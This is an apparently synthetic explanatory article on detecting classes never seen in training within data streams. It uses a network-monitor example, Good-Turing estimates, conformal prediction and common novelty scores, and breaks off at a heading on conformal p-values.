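# Novelty detection in open-world data streams: recognising classes never seen in training

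## What is an open-world stream, and why does a training set cover only part of it?

Novelty detection in data streams means noticing, as samples arrive, that some belong to a category the system never learned. The system is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or the record of a network connection, to one class from a list. A class is a named category, such as "cat", "port scan" or "pneumonia". To build a classifier, people collect examples, label each one with its class and fit a model to the labelled collection, called the training set. The list of classes is fixed when training ends, but inputs keep arriving, and some may belong to no class on the list.

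A data stream is a sequence of samples, possibly without end, that arrive one by one or in small batches. Network traffic, sensor readings and shopping transactions are examples. *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams* (Gaudreault, 2026) notes that, unlike with ordinary datasets, a system processing a stream has limited time for each prediction and cannot keep everything in memory. In the offline phase, engineers train an initial model on the known classes, meaning those with labelled examples in the training set. In the online phase, the model runs on the stream, where samples of new classes, absent from training, may appear.

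Most classifiers are built on the closed-world assumption that every sample met in use belongs to a known class. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives handwritten digits as a case where this is reasonable, since the only digits are 0 to 9. It is not reasonable for a camera on a public road, where the open-world assumption, that samples from new classes will turn up in use, fits better. Logicians and database researchers use the same phrase for a different idea, that a statement missing from a database may still be true.

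### The problem stated formally

Let Y be the set of all classes that can occur in the stream, and K the set of known classes. The closed-world assumption is that K = Y. The open-world assumption is that K ⊊ Y, meaning that Y contains every known class and at least one other. A sample x arriving at time t has a true class y, which the system cannot access. The classifier assigns every sample a class in K, so its answer may be right or wrong when y is in K, but is always wrong when y is outside K, however much data or computing power went into training.

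The designers know K exactly but Y only in part, which makes the problem difficult. Covariate drift and outliers are related problems, but they change neither set. Covariate drift is a change over time in the inputs from known classes, and an outlier is a single sample that lies far from the rest for any reason.

### A network monitor

Suppose a network monitor is trained to recognise three classes of connection: normal traffic, port scans (probes that look for open entry points on a machine) and password guessing. It is 95% accurate on those classes and handles 100,000 connections a day. Then a new kind of attack begins, accounting for 100 of the day's connections.

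The monitor correctly labels 94,905 of the 99,900 connections from known classes. It mislabels the other 4,995, along with all 100 connections that belong to none of them. Accuracy over the day falls from 95% to 94.9%. Ordinary variation in traffic would easily hide this drop, and measuring it would require labelling the day's connections by hand. Accuracy on a test set held back from the training data stays at 95%, because that set contains only the three known classes.

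Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) generalise this arithmetic in *Blind-Spot Mass*. If B is the share of samples from regions that the training data cover badly, overall accuracy equals (1 − B) times the accuracy on well-covered samples, plus B times the accuracy on the rest. For the monitor, B is 0.001, and accuracy is 0.95 on well-covered samples and zero on the rest, so overall accuracy is 0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 0.949. Missing a rare class therefore barely lowers overall accuracy, however much harm that class does.

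The classifier gives each of the 100 connections one of the three existing labels. Those labelled "normal" pass unnoticed, and those labelled "port scan" raise an alarm but send the analysts looking for the wrong thing. The analysts can't count on a low confidence score to warn them either, since according to Zhu and colleagues classifiers tend to be overconfident and place unknown samples in training classes.

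### Why coverage is partial

Some classes are missing from the training set because they are rare. In many domains, a few classes account for most samples and many others appear only occasionally. Malware (malicious software) is a well-measured case because analysts sort it into families of related programs. *EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark dataset, contains 6,787 labelled families. Twelve of them have more than 10,000 files each and together account for 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 families, nearly half, have five files or fewer.

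If a class makes up a share p of the stream, a training set of n random samples will miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a class that accounts for one sample in 10,000, a training set of 10,000 misses it 37% of the time, and a training set of 30,000 still misses it 5% of the time. If the stream contains thousands of such classes, a training set of either size will almost certainly miss some of them.

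The monitor's new attack accounts for one connection in a thousand. A random sample of 10,000 connections from the same traffic would miss it about once in 22,000 tries, so bad luck in sampling does not explain its absence from the training set. Either the attack did not exist when the makers collected their data, or it existed and nobody had labelled it.

A training set can include only classes that existed when it was collected. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a lung-disease model trained before COVID-19, which cannot reliably diagnose that disease. Malware also changes from year to year. *CITADEL* (2025), a study of malware detection under drift, reports that the Android malware collection LAMDA has 213 families in 2013 and 651 in 2022, though part of that growth may come from how people gathered and labelled the files. *EMBER2024* provides clearer evidence. Its test set includes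 75 families that are absent from its training set, each with at least ten files and together totalling 2,709. Families that common would be unlikely to be missing from such a large training set if the mix of malware had stayed the same.

Attackers and fraudsters, unlike a new illness, change the stream on purpose. Gaudreault counts zero-day attacks (attacks that defenders have not met before) and new types of fraud among the things a new class can represent in practice. A person who learns which attacks a monitor catches has a reason to build one that it misses, and a better training set makes this harder but not impossible. The past frequency of new attacks and frauds is a poor guide to when the next one will come.

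People also decide what counts as a class. In *Beyond the closed-world assumption*, Denzler, Rodner and colleagues point out that in factory quality control, even the expert who supervises the training usually does not know which defects production will turn out. They also ask whether a car in a lake is novel, abnormal or still simply a car. More data cannot settle that, because the answer depends on what the application is for. In the monitor's case, the training set may already have contained connections from the attack, but labelled "normal" rather than as a class of their own, because nobody had yet recognised them.

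Coverage also depends on how finely situations are divided. Pal and colleagues took 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors on two people, covering 14 activities. When they also distinguished the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement, the same recordings had to cover 78 states instead of 14. On a still finer grid, they estimate that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples, and they get roughly the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Nearly every specific diagnosis is rare among 275 admissions, so that figure reflects the small sample and the fine grid as much as anything about hospitals. Still, the results reasonably support the weaker claim that a stream can contain many poorly covered situations even if nothing about it has changed since training.

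### Robotaxis in 2026

Driverless taxis have run into several of these gaps in public. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show, and at least two Waymo robotaxis drove over exploding fireworks. One of them caught fire. Emmy Martin reported this in The New York Times, and The Star also ran the report as *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, explains that the industry uses "edge case" for a situation so unusual that nobody thought to program the car to handle it. Edge cases have become more common as the fleet has quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars, as a long tail would lead one to expect, because more cars meet more rare events each day. Waymo puts its rate of serious-injury crashes 94% below that of human drivers, so here too a good average exists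 alongside conspicuous gaps.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not accept "edge case" as a general excuse for failures by driverless cars. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes driverless cars that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to recognise and respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) dates the underlying letter to 8 July and treats Waymo as its target. The letter states that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". This objection is fair, because anyone could have foreseen traffic cones, and a developer whose cars mishandle them has not been diligent enough.

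NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall from the same spring. An empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Novelty detection would not have helped, because the software had a category for the water but lacked the right response. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, restricted where and in what weather they may drive. Small's account of the fireworks does not make clear whether that was a failure of recognition or of response.

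### The Good-Turing estimate

A training set can be used to estimate how often classes it lacks will appear. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park. If n samples include f₁ classes that occur exactly once, the chance that the next sample belongs to an unseen class is about f₁/n. For a collection of 10,000 malware files in which 150 families occur once, the estimate is 150/10,000, or 1.5%, so about 15 of the next 1,000 files from the same source should come from families not in the collection.

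Suppose the 10,000 files are shuffled into random order. The last file was new when it arrived if its family occurs exactly once in the collection. This is true of 150 files, so the last file had a 150 in 10,000 chance of being new. File 10,001 has almost the same chance. If pᵢ is the share of class i, the expected unseen share after n samples is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, while the expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The two differ by at most 1/n, here a hundredth of a percentage point.

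The method neither needs nor provides a list of the missing classes or an estimate of how many there are, so the 1.5% could consist of a few hundred unseen families or many thousands.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of samples, n. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, gives error bounds of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 files that is one percentage point, nearly as large as the estimate. The bound is a general guarantee, and the estimate can be much more accurate. In simulations in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), on two artificial distributions with 100 possible outcomes each, it tracked the true unseen share closely and varied less as observations accumulated. With few samples it varies widely, so *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which adapts the estimate to decide when to stop rerunning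 a clustering algorithm, combines it with other components.

*MOTIF* (2021) is a collection of roughly 3,100 malware files, of which 131 are the only member of their family, so the estimate comes to about 4%. Each file mistakenly given a made-up family name raises the estimate, because it also counts as a family of one. LAMDA has 24,791 one-off samples for 2020 alone, which may reflect evolving malware or labelling noise, according to *CITADEL*.

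### Predictions with room for an unseen class

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds the estimate into the classifier's output. It starts from conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of labels guaranteed to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as for at least 90% of samples on average. The guarantee assumes that the true label is among the classes seen in training. If half of all samples belong to unseen classes, sets made of seen labels can contain the true label at most half the time, whatever the target.

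Their solution is a "joker", a symbol that stands for all unseen labels at once. For each sample, the method tests the hypothesis that the label is new. The simplest test computes (f₁ + 1)/(n + 1), the Good-Turing estimate with a small correction, which for the malware collection is 151/10,001, again about 1.5%. If this value is at or below a limit chosen beforehand, say 2%, the joker is left out of the set. Otherwise it is normally included. This test gives every file the same value, so a sharper version also compares the sample's features with those of the one-off files. A file that resembles the common families more than any one-off file does gets the lowest possible value, 1/(n + 1), and needs no joker.

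Xie and colleagues tested this on photographs of 2,000 celebrities with a target of 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target when the reference set was small, because many test faces belonged to people who were not in it. The joker method met the target at every size from 2,000 to 6,000 images and used the joker less as the set grew. However, the best-performing variant lacks the strict guarantee, and its justification is partly asymptotic (it holds as the sample grows without limit) and partly experimental.

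The guarantee is also an average over all samples, which is a serious weakness for rare attacks. In simulations where new labels were scarce, the method always left out the joker, so it never covered an unseen label. It still met its target because very rare and unseen labels together made up only about 1% of the test samples. The monitor's new attack makes up 0.1% of the traffic, so a monitor with a 90% guarantee could miss all 100 of those connections every day and still meet the guarantee.

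All of this assumes that the next sample comes from the same source as the earlier ones. *NOVA* notes that the Good-Turing estimate concerns the generator that produced the batch. The shuffling argument fails when the source changes, because it treats the newest sample as if it could have appeared anywhere in the sequence, and a connection from an attack invented yesterday could not have appeared in last year's traffic. If the monitor's training set has several thousand examples of each of its three classes, no class occurs exactly once, so f₁ is zero and so is the estimated chance of meeting a new class. But the true share of new-class connections is 100 in 100,000, and a larger sample of last year's traffic would not have corrected the estimate.

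Xie and colleagues leave to future work both changing distributions and online use in which the list of seen labels grows. They suggest reweighting the reference samples when class frequencies change. That might help with a class that was rare and became common, but not with a class that has no samples to reweight.

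## How does novelty detection differ from outlier detection?

Estimates from last year's traffic can't reveal an attack invented yesterday, so a network monitor has to pick out the attack's connections as they arrive. Statisticians have long had methods for finding odd data points, or outliers. These methods do part of the job, but an outlier is not quite the same as a member of a new class.

Hawkins's definition of an outlier, which is the usual one, is a single observation that "deviates so much from the other observations" that people suspect a different mechanism produced it. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), a study of battery faults, repeats this definition. For example, a reading of 400°C in an office would make people suspect that the thermometer is broken.

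The definition leaves open how much deviation is enough. A 1969 version requires samples to deviate "markedly", a word that Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, want to make more quantitative. *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers* (2026) argues that both classic and contemporary definitions are hard to turn into algorithms. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give a definition that a computer can use. Let p(x) be the probability density of normal data at the point x, which is high where normal data are common. A point is odd if p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold. Applying this definition still requires estimating p from data and choosing τ.

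### What novelty detection adds

Gaudreault argues that a novelty detector must at least be able to decide whether a sample lies outside the known classes and whether a set of such samples forms a cohesive group. An outlier detector needs only something like the first ability.

The system searches, usually by clustering, for a cohesive group among the samples it has placed outside the known classes. The members of the group lie close together and ideally all belong to a single new class. Gaudreault calls such a group a novelty pattern. A pattern may turn out to be noise, or a known class whose inputs have changed, and one new class often produces several patterns. Gaudreault also concedes that nobody has formally defined "cohesive", so two detectors can both meet the requirement and disagree about the same samples.

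### One odd connection and forty similar ones

Suppose the monitor records two unusual events on the same day. One is a single connection that stayed open for nineteen hours and transferred almost no data. The other is a set of forty connections from different addresses, each sending nearly the same unusual number of bytes to the same little-used port.

The single connection is an outlier, perhaps caused by a program that hung. An analyst can glance at the record or delete it without losing much. Deleting the forty connections would be a mistake, because something produced them repeatedly and will probably produce more. The cause could be an attack or harmless new software on the company's laptops. An analyst should examine a few of the connections, find the cause and name it, so that the monitor can recognise later connections of the same kind.

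The local outlier factor, a common outlier score, gets this example backwards. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, defines the score as the average local density of a sample's k nearest neighbours divided by the sample's own local density, and says that k = 20 appears to work well in general. Local density can be approximated as one over the average distance to those 20 neighbours. Suppose ordinary connections lie about 1 unit from their neighbours, while both oddities lie about 30 units from all other traffic.

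- The single connection has a density of 1/30 and its neighbours have a density of 1, so it scores about 30.
- Each of the forty has 39 companions about 1 unit away, so its 20 nearest neighbours all come from the group. Its density is 1, theirs is 1, and it scores about 1, the same as an ordinary connection.

The detector flags the hung program but misses the attack. Setting k well above 40 would bring ordinary connections into the comparison and raise the scores of the forty attack connections, but the engineers would need to know roughly how big the group was before they found it.

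Suppose the engineers use the same score for novelty detection. They compute densities from training data they assume to be clean, and compare each new connection only with that data. All forty attack connections now lie 30 units from their nearest neighbours and score about 30, so clean training data let the monitor catch the attack. This is why novelties, as scikit-learn's guide describes them, can form a dense cluster where the training data are thin, but outliers cannot. However, the hung program also scores about 30, because each connection is scored separately. The monitor needs the grouping step to tell it apart from the attack.

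Some outlier detectors look for groups. Sánchez Vinces, Cordeiro and Faloutsos (2024), in *McCatch*, name fourteen existing methods, including the local outlier factor, that miss small groups whose members have close neighbours. McCatch estimates how far each point lies from its nearest neighbour, and how far any small group containing it lies from the nearest point outside the group. If either distance is large, it treats the point as an outlier. In a log of about 222,000 web connections, using each connection's duration and the bytes sent and received, the method found a group of 30 confirmed denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server by sending it too much data. This is nearly the case of the forty connections, so whether points appear singly or in groups does not reliably separate outliers from novelties.

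McCatch is still designed for a different goal from novelty detection. One of its axioms is that, all else being equal, the smaller of two groups gets the higher anomaly score. This suits a search for the strangest items in a finished dataset, but in a stream, forty similar connections are better evidence of a new class than four. By default, McCatch also treats any group larger than a tenth of the dataset as ordinary, and a new class that becomes common may well exceed that.

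### Starting data and next steps

The two tasks also start from different data. An outlier detector often works on a single dataset that mixes regular and odd observations. It treats the observations in dense regions as regular. A novelty detector starts from data that people take to be known.

They may be wrong, because if the monitor's training set contains early connections from the attack labelled "normal", the forty new ones will lie close to those and get ordinary scores.

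People also treat outliers and novelties differently. Ruff and colleagues observe that analysts often regard outliers as noise or measurement error and remove them, while novelties require updating the model to the "new normal". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) similarly distinguishes anomaly detection, which looks only for negative or peculiar samples, from novelty detection, which looks for concepts to add to the model. Gaudreault avoids calling new classes "anomalies" because the word often implies unwanted behaviour and a new class may be harmless.

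### Related tasks

Several other research areas deal with inputs that do not fit. The table gives their most common definitions.

| Task | Starting point | Flagged samples | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | One dataset, possibly with outliers in it | Observations far from the rest of that dataset | Removal or inspection |
| Anomaly detection | A definition or examples of normal behaviour, sometimes with a few anomalies mixed in | Departures from normal, such as a scratched part | An alarm |
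| One-class classification | Examples of a single class | Everything outside that class | Rejection |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled examples of several classes | Samples of any other class | Rejection, while the remaining samples get a known label |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Training data, usually with several labelled classes | Inputs from a different distribution, in practice mostly other classes | No prediction, or a handover to a person |
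| Novelty detection in streams | Labelled known classes, then a stream | Samples outside the known classes, and cohesive groups of them | Analysis of the group, and possibly a new class in the classifier |

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection are the hardest to tell apart. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the two address the same problem and differ mainly in how researchers test them. For open-set recognition, researchers usually split one dataset, for example training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing on all ten. For out-of-distribution detection, they train on one dataset and add images from others at test time, such as photographs of house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. The second test is often easier, because the new images differ in many ways besides their class.

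The phrase "different distribution" also covers unfamiliar images of known classes, such as a photograph of a known animal in a new style. Most researchers want a classifier to label such an image correctly, not reject it. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a system may do better to reject anything unlike its training data.

Neither task requires grouping the rejected samples. A monitor with perfect open-set recognition would reject all forty connections and the hung program, leaving the analysts with 41 separate alerts. Novelty detection in streams most closely resembles what Yang and colleagues call open-world recognition, in which a system detects new images, labels them as new classes and continues learning.

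### Disagreement over the words

Researchers use these terms inconsistently, and "novelty detection" is one of the least consistent. Yang and colleagues use it for detecting test samples that belong to none of the training classes, whether there is one class or many. They expect people to use the detected samples later, perhaps for further training, but the task itself is only to decide whether each sample is novel. Salehi and colleagues equate novelty detection with one-class classification, which makes it the special case of open-set recognition with one known class. By their definition, the monitor would not be doing novelty detection, because it has three known classes.

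Other authors distinguish anomaly detection from novelty detection by the training data. For Salehi and colleagues, and in *TAD-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for finding anomalous texts, novelty detection requires training data without anomalies, whereas anomaly detection also allows contaminated data. Astronomers have no consensus either, according to *SNAD* (2026), an account of a project that searches sky surveys for unusual objects. In that project, an outlier is whatever the algorithm scores as unusual, including artefacts, and an anomaly is an object that interests scientists, whereas Gaudreault uses "anomaly" for an unwelcome find.

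Ruff and colleagues use cats to illustrate another set of distinctions. If cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. They call all three "anomalies" because the methods for detecting them are essentially the same. Grouping them is reasonable for scoring single samples, which was their subject, but it would obscure the difference between the one connection and the forty.

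The terminology is still changing. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, studied work built on CLIP, a model that links images to text. They found no papers on open-set recognition with such models at leading conferences by June 2024, because researchers had made its tests part of out-of-distribution detection. The meaning of "out-of-distribution" had also changed. CLIP has learned from such a wide range of images that an input outside the user's classes may be familiar to it, so researchers count an image as out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named.

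Miyai and colleagues report that one-class novelty detection has reached about 99% on common image benchmarks, and that research on it has largely stopped. That figure measures how well a system can tell whether a single image belongs to one given class, not whether it can find a new class in a stream.

Stream researchers do not always require grouping either. Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, explains that established stream detectors must store unknown samples because they recognise patterns among them as well as marking them. Komorniczak's own method saves memory by reducing each sample to a single number and labelling it known or unknown, but it does only the first of Gaudreault's two tasks.

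### When a new class looks like scattered outliers

Outliers and new classes are harder to tell apart when the samples of a new class arrive far apart in time. Gaudreault calls this sparse arrival "concept scarcity" and considers it especially common where there is a lot of data and someone has a motive to hide, as in network security and financial fraud.

Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary connections, or about 1,000 a day, and stores flagged connections in a buffer for one day. If the attacker makes forty connections in an hour, they form an obvious group in the buffer. If the attacker makes one a day for forty days, the buffer never holds more than one of them, alongside about 1,000 false alarms. Each of the attacker's connections then looks like a stray outlier, and the monitor discards it the next day.

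The forty connections are just as similar in the slow attack as in the fast one. Gaudreault defines a group by closeness in the measured features and does not mention time, so the slow attack still counts as a new class. The monitor misses it because its memory is too short. A forty-day buffer would contain all forty connections, but also about 40,000 false alarms, some of which will resemble one another by chance. Gaudreault suggests keeping every sample for a while and keeping longer any that turn out to have close neighbours. In a review of work published up to July 2022, Gaudreault found no method designed to solve the problem directly.

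Gaudreault later tested how the order of arrival affects four stream algorithms on 24 datasets. Making consecutive samples less likely to share a class changed the average scores very little, but this is weak evidence that the algorithms can cope with a scarce new class. In that setting, the most recent class gets a tenth of the weight of any other class when the next sample is drawn. With two classes, the stream therefore switches class about 91% of the time, and the new class supplies about half of the samples until its samples run out. The monitor's new attack supplied one sample in a thousand, and a patient attacker could supply far fewer.

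An algorithm may mistake a class that disappears and returns for a new class each time. Some classes never form a group, such as the malware families in MOTIF that have only one file. A rule that requires several similar samples cannot recognise such a family as new, so the only options are to treat the file as an outlier or have a person examine it.

Spreading out an attack can make it less effective. A denial-of-service attack depends on volume and would do no harm at one connection a day. But someone stealing data can take a few records at a time, and can also vary the size and destination of each connection so that even a monitor with unlimited memory would find no cohesive group.

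## How can a single sample be flagged as it arrives?

A detector computes a novelty score s(x) for each sample x as it arrives and flags the sample if s(x) is above a threshold τ. The score should be higher for a sample that fits no known class. One example is the local outlier factor, which scored the forty connections in the network monitor's traffic. Lowering τ catches more samples from new classes but also raises more false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of known-class samples that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of new-class samples that it does not flag.

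In all the formulas here, a high score means that a sample is probably new. Many papers use the opposite sign, so familiar samples score high.

Ruff and colleagues define odd points by their probability density, which would be a natural score for each new sample. But density estimates can be misleading for complicated inputs such as images. Salehi and colleagues report that some neural networks built to estimate density give unfamiliar samples a higher density than familiar ones. Most detectors therefore use a substitute score, and each substitute relies on an assumption about where new classes will fall.

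### Classifier confidence

A neural classifier with K known classes computes K numbers for each sample, called logits, f₁ to f_K. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using a classifier's largest softmax probability to detect unfamiliar inputs. The corresponding novelty score is s(x) = 1 − max pᵢ, where pᵢ is the softmax probability of class i.

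Suppose the monitor computes logits for "normal", "port scan" and "password guessing", in that order, and connection A gets 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The largest probability is 403.4/407.1 = 0.991, so the novelty score is 0.009. The table compares A with two other connections.

| Connection | Logits | Largest probability | Softmax score | Negative maximum logit | Energy |
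|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 0 | 0.991 | 0.009 | −6 | −6.01 |
| B | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.335 | −2 | −2.41 |
| C | 1, −4, −5 | 0.991 | 0.009 | −1 | −1.01 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the softmax score flags only B, whose probability is split between two classes. C has weak evidence for every class but gets the same score as A, because its logits are A's minus 5 and subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

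Another reason the softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence is that the exponential function grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average probability of 91%, and typeface characters 92%. They still found the score useful, because unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower probabilities than correctly classified known ones, and a detector only needs that difference.

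Two other scores keep the information that softmax discards. The maximum logit score is s(x) = −max fᵢ. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced for this purpose in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/T)

where T is a constant, usually 1. Both scores rank C as the most novel of the three connections. Liu and colleagues give a real case from a classifier of animals and vehicles. It gave a known image a largest probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

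With T = 1, the logarithm of the largest probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Known samples tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so the two partly cancel in the softmax score. Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of known samples, but the usual training loss doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the differences between logits, as softmax does. In practice, known samples often do end up with low energy.

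The softmax score assumes that new classes fall near the borders between known classes, while the maximum logit and energy scores assume that new classes produce weak evidence for every known class. An attack that closely resembles ordinary traffic gets a high "normal" logit, so none of the three scores flags it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty about a sample's label is not the same as novelty.

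### Distance in feature space

Just before the logits, a neural classifier computes a longer list of numbers called features. A detector can measure how far a sample's features z lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this class by class. The engineers compute the mean μ_c of the features for each known class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is

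s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where known samples vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. A sample 5 units from the nearest mean in only the first feature scores 5²/1² = 25, while one 5 units away in only the second scores 5²/5² = 1.

This score assumes that each known class forms a single cluster, that the clusters have similar shapes, and that new classes fall far from all of them. "Normal" traffic may well break the first assumption. If it consists of short web requests and long backups, its mean lies in the empty space between them, and an attack that falls there gets a low score.

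The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by using the distance from z to its k-th nearest training sample, s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes. It assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, and with k above 1, a single stray training sample nearby does not make a new sample look familiar. However, the detector must store the training features and search them for every arriving sample, which is awkward in a stream with limited memory and time.

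Both distances also depend on the network keeping new classes apart from known ones. It may not, because training rewards only features that help separate the known classes. If byte count does not help distinguish port scans from password guessing or normal traffic, the network may discard it. It would then place the forty connections, which stood out by their byte count, among ordinary ones.

### One-class boundaries

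A one-class support vector machine, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues published in 2001, draws a boundary around the known data without using class labels. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two samples are, such as k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). This equals 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by γ. The score is

s(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

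where the xᵢ are training samples, and training determines the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. Most weights are zero, so the detector needs to store only the samples near or outside the boundary. A positive score places x outside the boundary. The engineers choose a parameter ν, and training then leaves at most a share ν of the training samples outside.

The kernel places the samples in a high-dimensional space, and the method looks for the flat surface that separates most of them from the origin by the widest margin. A sample far from all the training data has a similarity near 0 to every training sample, so its score is close to ρ. A connection 30 units away therefore gets almost the same score as one 300 units away.

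The method assumes that known samples fill a region that the training set outlines well, and that new classes fall outside it. If γ is too large, the boundary shrinks to small regions around individual training samples, and ordinary traffic falls outside them. If γ is too small, the boundary encloses the gaps where an attack may lie.

Deep SVDD trains a neural network φ to place known samples close to a centre c, then scores each new sample by its squared distance from that centre, s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖². Salehi and colleagues point out that the network can meet this training goal by mapping every input to the same point, which happens if training goes on too long. Samples from new classes then score as low as known ones.

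### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a sample into a short code and then rebuilds the sample from the code. Engineers train it on known data only and use the difference between the sample x and the rebuilt version x̂ as the score:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose the monitor describes each connection by four numbers between 0 and 1. The model reconstructs an ordinary connection, (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9), as (0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.8), giving a score of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. It reconstructs a connection from the new attack, (0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1), as (0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2), giving a score of 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.51.

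According to Salehi and colleagues, this method assumes that the autoencoder rebuilds unseen samples of known classes as precisely as training samples, and that it rebuilds new classes less precisely. Neither assumption always holds. If an autoencoder rebuilds an image perfectly but shifts it by one pixel, the error is large even though the class has not changed. An autoencoder that has learned to compress network traffic in general may also rebuild an attack quite well. Komorniczak's detector uses two autoencoders and is designed for streams that also drift.

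### An extra class for "none of these"

Engineers can also train the classifier on examples of what it should reject. They collect sample outliers, add an output number K + 1 for "none of these", and use its probability as the score:

s(x) = exp(f_{K+1}) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ), with the sum running from 1 to K + 1

If connection B's logits were 2, 1 and 0 for the known classes and 4 for the extra class, its score would be 54.6/(54.6 + 11.1) = 0.83.

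A related technique, outlier exposure, keeps the K original outputs and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over them for sample outliers. For the monitor, each class would ideally get a third, giving a softmax score of 0.67. Liu and colleagues do something similar with energy, adding a penalty to the training loss when a known sample has an energy above one limit or an outlier has an energy below another, higher limit. They took their outliers from a large collection of web images, after removing everything that also appeared in the known data.

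All these versions assume that new classes will resemble the collected outliers more than they resemble the known classes. A monitor trained on attacks recorded by other companies will probably reject similar attacks, but its scores for a new kind of attack depend on which side of the learned boundary the attack falls.

Sometimes there are no labelled outliers to collect. Systems that find objects in images are often trained on regions that seem to contain an object but match no labelled one, and these regions are treated as "unknown". Many of them are background or pieces of known objects, so the "unknown" class is trained on a mixture. In *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, Heo, Park and Park (2026) therefore compute two energies, one in a part of the feature space reserved for known objects and one in a part reserved for unknown ones,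 and use the difference between them to adjust the score. The system still depends on the guessed labels during training.

### Setting the threshold

A score of 25 or 0.335 has no meaning by itself. People often choose thresholds by intuition or by inspecting a plot, so they cannot tell how often they will flag ordinary samples by mistake (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*).

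The usual way to set the threshold τ needs only known data. The monitor's engineers hold back 10,000 connections from the known classes and compute their scores. For a false alarm rate of 5%, they set τ at the 9,500th lowest score, so that 500 of the connections lie above it. These connections must be kept out of the training set, because a model usually fits its training samples better than fresh ones, which would make the threshold too low.

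The engineers can't measure the miss rate on the held-back connections because these include no new attacks. They can estimate it by leaving a known class out of training and treating that class as new, but the next real attack may be easier or harder to detect than the one left out.

A threshold can also apply to a group of recent samples instead of one. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes an image classifier that compares the novelty scores of the latest 40 images with those of the first 300, which are assumed to contain nothing new. The researchers set the alarm to go off in 10% of 1,000 simulated runs without novelty. A longer window makes the comparison more reliable but delays the alarm. This method suits a class that arrives in bulk, but not a rare one like the new attack, which would account for an average of 0.04 of every 40 connections the monitor sees.

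### Conformal p-values

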